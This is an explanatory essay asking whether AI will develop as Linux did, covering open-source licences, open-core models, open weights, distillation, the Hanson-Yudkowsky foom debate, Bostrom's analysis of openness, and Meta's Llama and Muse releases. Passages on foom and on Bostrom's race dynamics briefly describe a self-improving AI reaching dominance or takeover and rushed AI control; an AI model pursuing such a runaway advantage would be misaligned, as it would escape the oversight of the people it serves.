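# Will AI develop as Linux did? Open-source software as a guide to whether advanced AI will have a shared base and proprietary adaptations

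## Open-source software, open core and open-weight models

Linux is a free operating system, the software that manages a computer's hardware and runs its other programs. Competing companies build their own products on it and sell them. People who draw the analogy between Linux and AI expect advanced AI to develop the same way. A testable version of their forecast is that most AI products will be built on an openly released base that competing firms share, and that those firms will earn their money from private additions to it.

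The claim about sharing fails if most AI products end up running on models that their developers keep proprietary and rent out. Competitors who rent the same model share a supplier, but that supplier can raise the price, alter the model or cut one of them off, which nobody can do to a firm that runs its own copy of Linux. The claim about earnings could fail even if rivals do share a base, because they might make very little from what they add to it if the profit goes to whoever sells the chips. "Most" also needs a unit, because the forecast would be right by number of products but wrong by revenue if thousands of small products ran on free models while the bulk of customers' spending went to a handful of proprietary ones.

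In a statement on AI openness, the digital and technology ministers of the G7 (2026), a group of seven large advanced economies, called open-source software a cornerstone of their economies and wrote that openness in AI could play a similar role. They added that people still disagree about what "open-weight" and "open source" mean when applied to AI.

### Source code, licences and upstream

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a programming language that other programmers can read. A compiler translates this text into the numerical instructions that a processor carries out. A customer who has only the compiled program can run it but can barely read it, let alone change it, and so depends on whoever holds the source code for changes. Sellers of proprietary software usually ship the compiled program and keep the source code.

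Users of commercial computers in the 1950s had direct access to the source code, according to *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025). The free software movement formed in the 1980s in response to proprietary software, and argued that everyone should be free to run, study, change and share programs. The term "open source" came later, as a name for the same practices without the movement's politics, which had put companies off. The Open Source Initiative, founded in 1998, maintains the definition of open source and approves the licences that meet it.

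A licence matters because copyright law forbids most copying and alteration by default. Permissive licences, such as the MIT and BSD licences, let anyone build the code into a proprietary product without publishing any source code, so long as they keep the copyright notice. Copyleft licences require anyone who distributes the program, changed or unchanged, to pass on the same rights, including access to the source code. Linux uses the best-known copyleft licence, the GNU General Public License. This requirement applies only to distribution, so a company that alters Linux for its own servers and never distributes a copy may keep its alterations private. Both kinds of licence count as open source. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) gives Linux and BSD as examples of two open-source licensing models. Code that anyone can read but not freely use is called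 "source available", and Paris and colleagues class it as proprietary.

Licences leave many decisions about sharing code to a company's own interest. Suppose a company sells cash registers that run Linux, and the receipt printer freezes whenever a register wakes from sleep. An engineer traces the fault to the driver, the code that lets the operating system control the printer, and fixes it by changing eleven lines. Because the company ships the altered driver in its machines, copyleft requires it to offer the altered source code, but only to the people who receive them. If it does no more than that, its staff will have to fit those eleven lines into every new version of Linux and test them again. It could instead send the fix upstream, to the maintainers of the original project. If they accept it, they will include it in the next release and look after it from then on. A rival register maker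 would get the fix free, but shops do not choose a register for its printer driver, and the company would still have its stock-keeping software to sell.

If maintainers refuse a change or take a project in a direction its users dislike, anyone may copy the code and develop it independently, which programmers call a fork. In 2023 the company HashiCorp put Terraform, its widely used tool for configuring cloud servers, under a more restrictive licence. Dissatisfied users and competitors forked the last open version as OpenTofu, with the backing of the Linux Foundation. Forking takes a lot of work, because those who do it must maintain the copy themselves and gradually lose the benefit of work on the original, but the possibility of a fork still limits what an owner can do to its users.

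### Two meanings of open core

Discussions of the Linux analogy often borrow the phrase "open core", which has two meanings that point to quite different industries.

Andrew Lampitt, of the business-software company Jaspersoft, proposed the term "open core" for a business model in August 2008. *Does “Open Core” Actually Differ from Proprietary Relicensing?* (Kuhn, 2010) reproduces his definition, in which the company publishes the core under the GPL. Customers who want to embed the core in a closed product pay for an exemption from the copyleft condition. Others buy an annual subscription that includes technical support, legal indemnity and extra features, and training costs extra. In a later post, *Open-Core Licensing* (Lampitt, 2009), he wrote that he had only described what Jaspersoft and other successful vendors were already doing. He also predicted that most new software companies would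 work this way within five to ten years.

Selling exemptions from copyleft requires a single owner, because only the copyright holder can offer the same code on different terms. The company must therefore get outside contributors to sign over their rights or grant it a very broad licence. Bradley Kuhn, a long-standing free-software advocate, objected that this lets one company alone sell proprietary add-ons, and he thought a for-profit company would sooner or later use all the power this gave it. His examples include the database firm MySQL AB, which began by selling exemptions to customers who wanted them and, by his account, ended up falsely telling prospective customers that they had broken the GPL. Kuhn was campaigning against the model and chose his cases to discredit it, but the dependence on one owner follows from copyright law.

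GitLab, which makes a platform where programmers store code and work on it together, is a milder and more recent example. Its core carries the permissive MIT licence, so other firms may run competing services on it, and the company draws almost all its revenue from subscriptions to paid tiers. GitLab decides whether to make a feature open by asking who cares most about it. Features are open if the likely buyer is an individual programmer and proprietary if it is a manager or an executive. The company promises never to move an open feature into a paid tier. In its handbook, GitLab calls it "a hard decision" when a volunteer offers a free version of something the company sells, and lists twelve questions to weigh, including whether many customers chose the paid tiers for that feature. Deb Bryant of Red Hat, which sells a supported version of Linux, criticised open-core firms over this conflict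 in 2019, saying they limited participation to protect their premium features.

The other meaning describes an industry in which many rivals build on a base that none of them owns, and each keeps its own additions private. The copyright in Linux belongs to thousands of contributors and their employers, so no company can sell exemptions from its licence or make the next version proprietary. Red Hat sells support for Linux, Google built the Android phone system on it, and Amazon rents out servers that run it. Linux has no paid features, so none of these companies has a reason to reject a printer fix for competing with one.

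The forecast about AI uses this industry-wide meaning. GitLab's success is therefore weak evidence for the forecast, as would be the success of an AI developer that gave away a small model to sell access to a large one. An openly licensed model from a single developer can still serve as a shared base, since rivals may keep using the published version indefinitely. But that developer decides whether to release another version, and in this respect the model is more like GitLab's core than like Linux.

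### Weights, training and distillation

The Open Source Initiative defines an AI model as an architecture (the plan of its calculations), its weights and the code for running it. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. A language model takes text as input and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. A model acquires its weights from patterns in data; nobody writes them by hand. All Things Open, an open-source community site, contrasts this with ordinary software, which a compiler produces directly from source code.

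Most of that learning happens in pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage. The model starts with more or less random weights and predicts each next fragment of a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly so that the model would have given the correct fragments a higher probability. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. Post-training then adapts it to particular tasks or behaviour, using worked examples or grades for its answers. Fine-tuning is the most common form. For example, a law firm might continue training the model on a few thousand of its own contracts, at a tiny fraction of the cost of pretraining.

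In these terms, the forecast is that competitors will share the pretrained model, and often much of its general post-training, but keep their adaptations private. A firm can adapt a model without changing its weights, for example by connecting it to the firm's customer records, giving it tools such as a search engine or a payment system, or building an application around it.

Even with the weights, a user may lack the hardware to run a model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, and they must be held in fast memory for the model to answer at a reasonable speed. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, a survey by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk, calls Kimi K3 impractical to run locally. IBM's Granite models, at 30 billion parameters or fewer, are small enough for a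 company to run on its own premises.

Distillation means training one model on another's answers to questions, millions of them in RedMonk's description. Developers distil their own large models into small, cheap ones. Google distils Gemma from Gemini, and Anthropic distils Haiku from Opus. Because the method needs only the answers, anyone with a paid account can in principle distil a proprietary model without access to its weights, which is why many developers forbid it in their terms of service. Distillation therefore makes a proprietary model harder to keep exclusive than proprietary source code.

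### From proprietary to fully open

The G7 ministers sorted released models into four tiers. The table lists these tiers alongside proprietary models, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls.

| Type | Weights | Licence | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | Kept by the developer | Terms of service | Not released | Not released |
| Weights available | Free to download | Restricts use, for example by purpose or country | Not required | Not required |
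| Open weights | Free to download | Open-source licence | Not required | Not required |
| Open-source AI | Free to download | Open-source licence | Released | Released, or described where release is legally or technically impossible |
| Open-source AI with open data | Free to download | Open-source licence | Released | Released in full |

In looser everyday usage, people call a model open-weight if they can download its weights, whatever the licence forbids, and fully open if its developer has also published the training code and either the data or enough about the data to rebuild the model. Licences can differ even within one model family. RedMonk reports that Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of its Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open-source licence and the 2.4-trillion-parameter version under one that restricts commercial use. Such restrictions matter most for the forecast,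 because a rival can build a business on the smaller version without asking Alibaba but cannot count on doing so with the larger one.

The legal basis of licences for weights is also less certain than that of licences for code, because it is not settled whether copyright covers weights at all. If it does not, an open-source licence that relies on copyright cannot bind people who use the weights. The Linux Foundation has written a licence for models, OpenMDW, and submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative in August 2026. The discussion of its merits ran to more than ninety messages.

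The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI dates from October 2024. It keeps the four freedoms of open-source software: anyone may use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The hard part was finding an equivalent of source code, which the Open Source Initiative treats as the "preferred form" for making modifications. The definition requires the developer to release the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The data itself may stay private, which the Open Source Initiative defends by citing cases where publication would be unlawful or wrong. For example, patients may agree to the use of their records in training but not to their publication, and European copyright law permits training on protected works but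 not redistributing them.

Many in the open-source world rejected the compromise. The free-software news site FOSS Force (2025) reported that two prominent critics were still unpersuaded a year later: Amanda Brock, who heads the British industry body OpenUK, and Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open source for software. The most common complaint was about the missing data. The reasoning, as Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, is that weights encode statistical properties of the data, so the data plays the role that source code plays in a program. The G7 ministers partly sided with the critics. They accept a description in place of the data only where publishing the data is legally or technically impossible, as the Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped to draft their text, acknowledges. The wording may change again,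 since the Open Source Initiative has begun a series of meetings on the definition's future (*Open Source AI Salons*, 2026).

Few models reach even the contested standard. RedMonk (2026) checked the licences of 68 models in May 2026 and classed 28 as closed, 20 as weights-available, 20 as open-weights and none as open-source AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data information that the Open Source Initiative asks for. Some fully open models do exist. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, trains its OLMo models entirely on open datasets, and a public consortium in Switzerland has released a national model with its weights, data and training code. But Smith and colleagues observe that such projects get less attention and use than the large corporate models. If AI firms come to share a base in the next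 few years, it will most likely consist of open-weight models. Users can run and fine-tune these but, as Marcus stresses in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, cannot inspect or improve them nearly as much as they could with source code.

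## Early forecasts about whether AI developers would share their work

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether a single AI project could leave all the others behind, in a series of blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky thought one AI might improve itself so fast that it went from unnoticed to dominant within weeks, a leap the two men called "foom". Hanson expected many projects to advance together because each would use what the others had learned. Their debate took place about a decade before the first open-weight language models and included an early form of the argument over whether rival AI developers would come to share a base.

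Hanson began on 12 November with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools for improving its own tools. UberTool may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would make such a plan believable, and gave Douglas Engelbart as the closest real example. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would speed up the building of better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically more productive than others, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

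On 16 November Hanson listed the conditions that decide how far the best competitor in an industry gets ahead of the rest. Leads grow when competitors differ widely in resources, when early wins make later ones easier, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink when information leaks, especially if competitors use the same standards and so can understand what leaks. Hanson thought leaks were the main reason that farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than earlier breakthroughs in the history of life. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added that competitors with very different designs would differ more in performance, and that those with different values would be less willing to share. He thought Engelbart had been more likely to share the mouse with fellow scientists than AI projects with conflicting aims would be to cooperate. The two men agreed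 on what makes a lead large or small but disagreed about how similar AI systems would be.

### Architecture and content

Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting little sharing were mainly technical. The AI systems of 2008 used so many different designs that nobody could buy a standard package of learned knowledge and plug it into a new system. If two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it, Yudkowsky wrote, their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language". A programmer would find it easier to let the new system learn everything from scratch. For the same reason, he expected that improvements to one AI's program would not spread to others. He allowed that AIs built by the same programmers on one architecture might, with a fair amount of work, share what they had learned.

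Hanson answered on 6 December in a post called "Shared AI Wins". He argued that new technologies first appear in a wide variety of designs, as cars did when some of them ran on steam, and converge as people find out what works and as differing from everyone else becomes a greater disadvantage. In his view, visionaries could get by with incompatible designs, and academic researchers neglected compatibility because they cared more about papers than about working systems. He expected commercial developers to try much harder to match standards and share sources. He thought anyone who started from scratch would rarely beat an established group whose common standards let improvements accumulate.

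The next day, in "Wrapping Up", Hanson distinguished a system's content, meaning its small modular features, from its architecture, meaning its most important and least modular ones. Content included facts, such as the capital of France, and anything else that helps a system focus its attention well. "Architecture" has much the same meaning for today's language models, and their content is mostly in the weights.

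He then asked his readers to imagine a large community of AI developers with real customers, who mostly use the same architecture and share their content. Their AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, and the more they have, the faster they accumulate it. The whole industry might grow very quickly under these conditions, but no member would get far ahead of the others, as some invented figures illustrate. If a hundred developers each add one unit of content a month to a common stock, each can draw on 1,200 units after a year. A developer that works alone, even ten times as fast as any of the others, has 120. A developer that uses the common stock but keeps its own additions secret has 1,200 units against everyone else's 1,188, a lead of 1%.

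A better architecture could change this result. If the lone developer found a design that made each unit eleven times as productive, its 120 units would be worth 1,320 of anyone else's. If the new design could also use the common stock, a much smaller advantage would put its owner well ahead until the idea leaked. So Hanson thought the dispute depended on how powerful architectural insights are and how quickly one project could find them. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it about a million times, and he thought even that was not nearly enough for the takeover Yudkowsky feared. In the AI research he had looked at, he had seen endless variations on a few recycled architectures, in systems that had far too little content.

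The two men debated in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, where Yudkowsky guessed that AI still needed about ten major insights. He compared AI projects with species, arguing that humans' better architecture had let them outcompete animals that had existed for millions of years longer. Hanson replied that if a group of people with somewhat better brains lived alone in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it had built up so much more culture.

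These comparisons differ in whether the newcomer can use what others have learned. The people in the forest could leave and go to school, but a chimpanzee cannot learn most of what humans know, however long it lives among them. A new AI project would be like the forest people if it could use other projects' content, and more like the chimpanzee if it could not.

### Common designs but separate models

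Hanson was right that designs would converge. Researchers at Google published a neural-network architecture called the Transformer in 2017, and nearly all leading language models now use some version of it. When one developer publishes an improvement, others can often use it in their own models.

Hanson was less accurate about where the content would come from. He admired Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a database by hand, and called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture. Developers of language models have since come close to achieving that. By 2011 Hanson allowed that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind. But he had also told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humanity had already worked out, and language models do this when they are pretrained on human writing.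 However, each developer can collect much of that knowledge from public text, so it needs its rivals' content less than Hanson supposed.

People who have revisited the debate disagree about who was right on sharing. Those who favour Hanson point to the common architecture and to the many developers who build applications on models trained by others. Those who favour Yudkowsky point out that developers of large models have mostly trained each new one from scratch, discarding what the old one had learned.

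Both sides were partly right. A neural network's weights have no labels, and two networks that start from different random weights may recognise apples equally well using quite different weights. Copying weights from one into the other therefore produces nonsense, even if their architectures are identical, so Yudkowsky's apple is a good description of two separately trained language models. But the weights of two fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model still largely correspond, and developers can sometimes combine what the versions have learned by averaging their weights. Yudkowsky's exception for AIs with the same architecture was too generous, and Hanson's convergence on one architecture was not enough, because the models usually also need to come from the same pretrained model. Competitors who each pretrain their own model mostly cannot trade what their models learn, although those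 who start from the same released model can trade some of it.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, works even between models of quite different design because both use ordinary text. Neither man's 2008 argument about sharing took account of distillation. It considerably weakens the barrier Yudkowsky described, although the model that learns this way does not acquire everything the original can do.

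Retraining from scratch also slows down a project that works alone. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the research organisation Forethought estimates that training a leading system takes about three months. If the first AI able to do all AI research takes as long to train, Forethought estimates from simple models that a runaway cycle of software improvements is unlikely to finish within ten months. It considers a faster cycle much more plausible if training runs have shortened to a month or less by then, and improvements made after training might avoid the need to retrain. A cycle lasting months would still be much slower than the weeks Yudkowsky had in mind, and would give rivals more time to copy what leaks.

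### Bostrom on openness

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about whether AI developers could share their work. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, examined what would happen if they did. Bostrom used "openness" to mean releasing all relevant source code as soon as practical and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas freely. Leading developers already did much of this. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and the recently founded OpenAI had made openness part of its brand.

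Bostrom expected further openness to spread existing techniques only a little faster in the short run, because so much was already public. He was less sure about the medium run, in which developers have time to do new research. A firm that cannot keep its ideas exclusive earns less from them and so has less reason to pay for research. But it can still profit from having an idea first while others work out how to copy it, and doing its own research makes it better able to follow everyone else's. It may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom gives the example of a software company that gives away its program to increase demand for its consulting and technical support, which is close to how Red Hat makes money from Linux. Employers also had to let their researchers publish to hire the best ones, who were eager to make a reputation.

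He thought that a single laboratory that chose to be more open about its basic research would probably speed up progress somewhat. He could not say whether a law or custom that pushed every developer towards openness would speed or slow progress, because it might reduce both duplicated work and spending on research. This distinction still matters for the Linux analogy because a company that releases one model can still earn money from its proprietary ones, but an industry in which everyone released everything would need another source of income.

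Bostrom expected openness to make the race to build very advanced AI closer in the long run. If all developers have the same algorithms, or even the same source code, they differ mainly in their computing power and data, and more of them can build systems near the state of the art. This is much the same mechanism as Hanson's, but Bostrom was more worried about the result. A developer might need six months to build and test a way of controlling its AI after the rest of the system is finished. With a long lead it can wait, but in a close race it may be overtaken by a less careful developer. The same applies if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Bostrom also saw a benefit in a close race, which would make it harder for a small group to monopolise advanced AI.

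Bostrom thought that whether openness would favour small developers depended on what was limiting progress. If computing power is scarce, shared algorithms give an advantage to whoever can buy the most of it, usually rich companies and governments. If only one last idea is missing, shared research gives a small group a better chance, because it can add that idea to everyone else's work without repeating the earlier discoveries. Bostrom said it was unclear which of these would hold. Computing power has since become a major constraint for the leading language models, so publishing methods openly has not put small groups on an equal footing with the largest companies.

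### The cost of training and the sale of access

Bostrom's definition of openness covers code and ideas but does not mention trained weights. A developer could meet it and still keep its model proprietary, because anyone with only the code would have to repeat the training to get a similar model. This made little difference when training was cheap. Now that training is very expensive, releasing the code without the weights gives outsiders a description of how to make a model, but not a model they can build on.

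The cost of training played little part in the 2008 argument about sharing. Yudkowsky made fun of an acquaintance who insisted that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars, and guessed that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind about as capable as a human's. Hanson put differences in resources first on his November list but did not return to them in "Shared AI Wins" or "Wrapping Up". By 2011 he gave hardware more weight, writing that AI succeeds when computers become cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously.

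Cost matters to his argument because he pictured content as many small pieces. Each developer could make a few cheaply and share them, as the cash-register company in the Linux example shares its eleven-line printer fix. But pretraining produces most of a language model's content in one long, expensive run. Small companies cannot make such a model by contributing a few weights each, so a shared base has to come from someone who can pay for the whole run or from a group that agrees in advance to split the cost.

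The 2008 posts on sharing also left out the sale of access. Hanson assumed that AI developers would have customers, but did not ask what form their sales would take. A developer that sells a model's answers but keeps the weights private leaks less of its content, because rivals can at best train their own models on its answers and cannot examine the model itself. OpenAI did this in 2020, when it began selling access to GPT-3 without releasing the weights. UberTool had to live on its investors' money and a few minor patents while it kept its best tools to itself, whereas a company that rents out a proprietary model can sell to much of the economy while keeping its secrets.

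## The case that AI will repeat the history of Linux

Computer makers in the early 1990s earned good money from proprietary operating systems, much as AI developers now do from selling access to proprietary models. Within twenty years they had lost most of that business to Linux, which anyone could copy for free. People who expect AI to repeat this history think today's leading developers will lose most of their business to open models.

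### How Linux displaced Unix

Programmers at AT&T's Bell Labs began writing the Unix operating system in 1969. By the early 1990s, several computer makers sold their own proprietary versions of it for servers, the machines that store data and run programs for many users. Sun Microsystems had Solaris, IBM had AIX and Hewlett-Packard had HP-UX, and each ran mainly on its maker's own processors. A bank that chose Sun therefore got its computers, operating system and support from one company. The blogger peteridah, who trained to administer Sun's systems, recalls in *Open-Weight Déjà Vu* that no responsible bank would then have trusted its main systems to "software assembled by hobbyists on the internet".

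In August 1991 Linus Torvalds, a 21-year-old student in Helsinki, told an internet discussion group that he was writing a free operating system as a hobby, and he released the first version of Linux the next month. He had written only the kernel, the part that shares out the processor and memory among programs. Richard Stallman's GNU project, which began in 1983, had already produced most of the other parts of a free system but had no working kernel. Torvalds at first forbade anyone to charge for copies of Linux, but early in 1992 he switched to GNU's General Public License, which let companies sell it.

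Torvalds had written his kernel for the Intel processor in his own PC. Dozens of companies made PCs and competed on price, and Intel sold far more processors than Sun did, so it could spread its development costs over more units. In the 1990s Linux was worse than Solaris at running one large machine with many processors. That mattered little to a company that could divide its website's visitors among many cheap PCs, as Google did with its search engine. Moving to Linux was also fairly easy, because Torvalds had imitated Unix closely enough that most Unix programs needed only modest changes.

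Large, cautious customers still wanted a supplier they could hold responsible. In December 2000 IBM announced that it would spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001, although it sold its own version of Unix. It earned much more from hardware, consulting and other software than from Unix, and it could sell all of these to Linux users. Early in 2002 an IBM executive said the company had already recovered most of the money.

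Sun's revenue fell from about $18 billion in the year to June 2001 to about $11 billion two years later. Much of the drop came from the end of the dot-com boom, when internet companies stopped buying servers and bankrupt ones sold theirs second-hand. But when demand recovered, many customers bought Intel machines running Linux instead of Sun's servers. Sun published most of the source code of its Solaris operating system in 2005, too late to win them back. In 2009 Oracle agreed to buy the company for roughly $7.4 billion.

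By then Linux was spreading into markets that had barely existed when Sun was at its height. Amazon began renting out servers by the hour in 2006, and because Linux had no licence fee, its customers could run a thousand machines for a day without buying a thousand licences. The first phone with Google's Android, which is built on the Linux kernel, went on sale in 2008, and most of the world's smartphones now run Android. All 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers have run Linux since 2017.

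### Who wrote it and who made the money

Volunteers started Linux, but companies soon paid for most of the work. The Linux Foundation, the industry body that employs Torvalds, reported in 2017 that developers known to be unpaid had written only about 8% of recent changes to the kernel, while Intel's staff had written 13% and Red Hat's 7%. More than 15,000 people from over 1,400 companies had contributed since 2005. Intel paid its engineers to make Linux run well on Intel processors, and other companies worked on the parts they needed, so no company had to pay for the whole system.

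Few of these companies made much money from selling Linux itself. IBM bought the most successful of those that did, Red Hat, for $34 billion in 2019. Amazon's cloud business had revenue of about $35 billion that year. In peteridah's account, the largest fortunes went to companies such as Google, Amazon, Facebook and Netflix, which no longer had to rent an operating system. Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, called Linux a cancer in 2001, when it threatened sales of Windows. Microsoft now rents out Linux servers through its cloud service. peteridah concludes that free software at one level of the industry moved the concentration of power to another level, since the big cloud companies became far more powerful than Sun had ever been.

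Android shows how a company can keep control of a product it gives away. Phone makers can use the basic system for free, but most customers also want Google's app store and maps, which are proprietary and available only on Google's terms. Android has a shared base with private additions, as in the forecast for AI, but Google owns the most valuable additions and also leads development of the base.

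### The desktop

Linux has never been the leading system on desktop computers, even though it is free there too. Its share of desktop web traffic first passed 4% in 2024, according to the analytics firm StatCounter. Most people use whatever system comes with their computer, which for most PCs has been Windows. The office programs and games they wanted also ran on Windows, and adapting a Windows program to run on Linux took much more work than adapting a Unix program.

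Price alone could not overcome this. In 2007 the Taiwanese company Asus released a small, cheap laptop, the Eee PC, with Linux installed. Microsoft had been about to stop selling Windows XP, but kept offering it cheaply to makers of such laptops. By early 2009 the great majority of these laptops sold in American shops ran Windows.

AI models are more like servers than desktops in how easily developers can replace them. A developer can often switch an application from one language model to another with little new code, because both take in and produce ordinary text. But a customer whose assistant has years of their personal history, or connects to everything else they use, may find it as hard to leave as Windows.

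### Zuckerberg's letter

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the fullest case for the analogy in a letter of 23 July 2024, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, then its newest family of language models, on the same day. Zuckerberg called Llama open source, although its licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission.

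He recalled that big technology companies had each invested heavily in a proprietary Unix, and that people found it hard to imagine such advanced software being developed any other way. Developers first took up Linux because they could change it as they liked and because it cost less. Over time it gained a broader ecosystem of tools, services and hardware made by other companies, and became more advanced and more secure than any proprietary Unix. Zuckerberg probably meant that the large ecosystem brought in the work that improved Linux, though he did not spell out the connection.

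Zuckerberg thought AI had already taken the first of these steps. Developers could fine-tune Llama on their own data, and could run its largest version for about half the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The ecosystem was forming too, as Amazon, Nvidia and the data company Databricks launched services to help developers adapt the models. As for technical superiority, Llama 2 had matched only an older generation of models in 2023, while Llama 3 competed with the best. He expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025. He also believed that most developers would begin to use mainly open models with the release of Llama 3.1.

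He wrote that Meta could afford to give its models away because it did not sell access to them. Its revenue comes from advertising, and cheaper AI would improve the services that carry the adverts. He expected competition to stay so close that releasing any one model would give away little advantage. He also resented the rules that Apple imposes on Meta's phone apps, and did not want to depend on another company's platform again. If only Meta used Llama, nobody would build tools for it, and it would decline as the proprietary Unixes had. Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its designs for servers and data centres, because suppliers standardised on them.

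The analogy is weakest in its prediction that Llama would become technically superior, as Linux did. The benefits Zuckerberg expected from other companies included tools, efficiency improvements and chips that ran Llama well, but he did not list better weights. Linux overtook Unix because thousands of engineers at many companies improved the kernel, whereas each new Llama would be better mainly because Meta had paid for another training run. Llama's progress therefore depended on Meta's skill and willingness to spend, much as Solaris's had depended on Sun's.

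### What Meta did next

The prediction that Llama would lead the industry from 2025 was wrong. In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models and announced a third, Behemoth, with nearly two trillion parameters. Critics alleged that benchmark answers had contaminated the training data, which would have inflated the models' test scores, as *Life After Llama* recounts. Meta denied it. Llama got a "middling reaction" from users and in independent rankings, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta never released Behemoth's weights, as RedMonk notes.

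In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. A month later Zuckerberg published an essay on "superintelligence", AI more capable than any human. He warned that the risks would require Meta to be careful about which models it released (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*).

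Meta's rebuilt laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without its weights. Only selected partners could connect their own software to it, which made it more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals (Fortune, 2026). Meta said it hoped to open later versions. In August it announced a small open model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks" (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). On 2 September it released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would ever open that model (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

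Meta released the promised weights on 15 October 2026 as Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that they are for version 1.2. The model has 816 billion parameters and can run on two linked desktop computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the extra safety training it received before release. But three days earlier Meta had launched a stronger series, Muse Wonder, which it offers only through its own services. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) cites Wang's explanation that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for reasons of security and performance.

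Two of the reasons in Zuckerberg's letter no longer describe what Meta does. He wrote that Meta did not sell access to models, but developers now reach Muse Wonder through a Meta programming interface, and its larger version is for subscribers to Meta's coding product (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). He also wrote that releasing a model gave away little, but a company that believed this would have no reason to hold back its best model for the sake of performance.

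The new licence also restricts more companies than Llama's did. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, reads it as requiring any company that earns more than $20 million a month to make a separate agreement with Meta before building products on Muse Spark Open. That threshold, $240 million a year, covers many ordinary businesses, whereas Llama's limit of 700 million users affected only a few very large companies. The conditions extend to models derived from Muse Spark Open and to its output. Lambert expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations, but a large competitor could hardly rely on lax enforcement for its main product.

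Zuckerberg's other prediction, that most developers would turn to open models, has held up better, though the shift came late. Lorica (2026), in *Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win*, cites figures from Vercel, whose gateway lets developers send requests to many different models. Open models' share of its traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. This jump came about two years after the release of Llama 3.1, so that model was not the turning point, at least among these developers. RedMonk links the growth in use to the rapid improvement of Chinese open models. Vercel's customers may not be typical, because developers who use a gateway can switch models most easily.

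### Good enough and cheap

Meta's difficulties damaged Zuckerberg's version of the argument much more than the general one, because other companies kept releasing weights. Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, had already restated the argument without relying on Meta. In *We Have No Moat* (February 2025), written shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, he argued that open developers could now copy any advance so quickly that the profit would go to whoever offered the best security and the easiest products. He pointed out that when OpenAI released a research assistant, the open-model company Hugging Face had a rougher version a day later. Researchers at Stanford had also taught an open model to reason through problems step by step, using a thousand worked examples and 26 minutes of training, for about $30.

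Zemlin acknowledged that the underlying model in the Stanford experiment had cost far more than $30. His examples show that people can adapt a strong open model quickly and cheaply, but are weaker evidence that somebody will keep supplying new ones.

Lorica, who writes about data and AI, watched Linux displace Solaris and argued in September 2026 that something similar will happen to AI models. In his argument, open models need only be good enough for a given job and cheaper than the alternative, not technically superior, so proprietary models can stay ahead on difficult tasks and still lose most of the work. He cites a comparison in which an open model did nearly as well as two of Anthropic's at roughly a fifth of the cost per completed task. Once a model's weights are public, any number of companies can run it and undercut each other on price, which can't happen when only the developer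 runs the model. Customers also gain control over the models they depend on.

RedMonk judges that in November 2025 the best proprietary models became good enough to change the software industry, and that open models reached that level by the summer of 2026. From then on, a customer who was satisfied with the November models could choose mainly on price.

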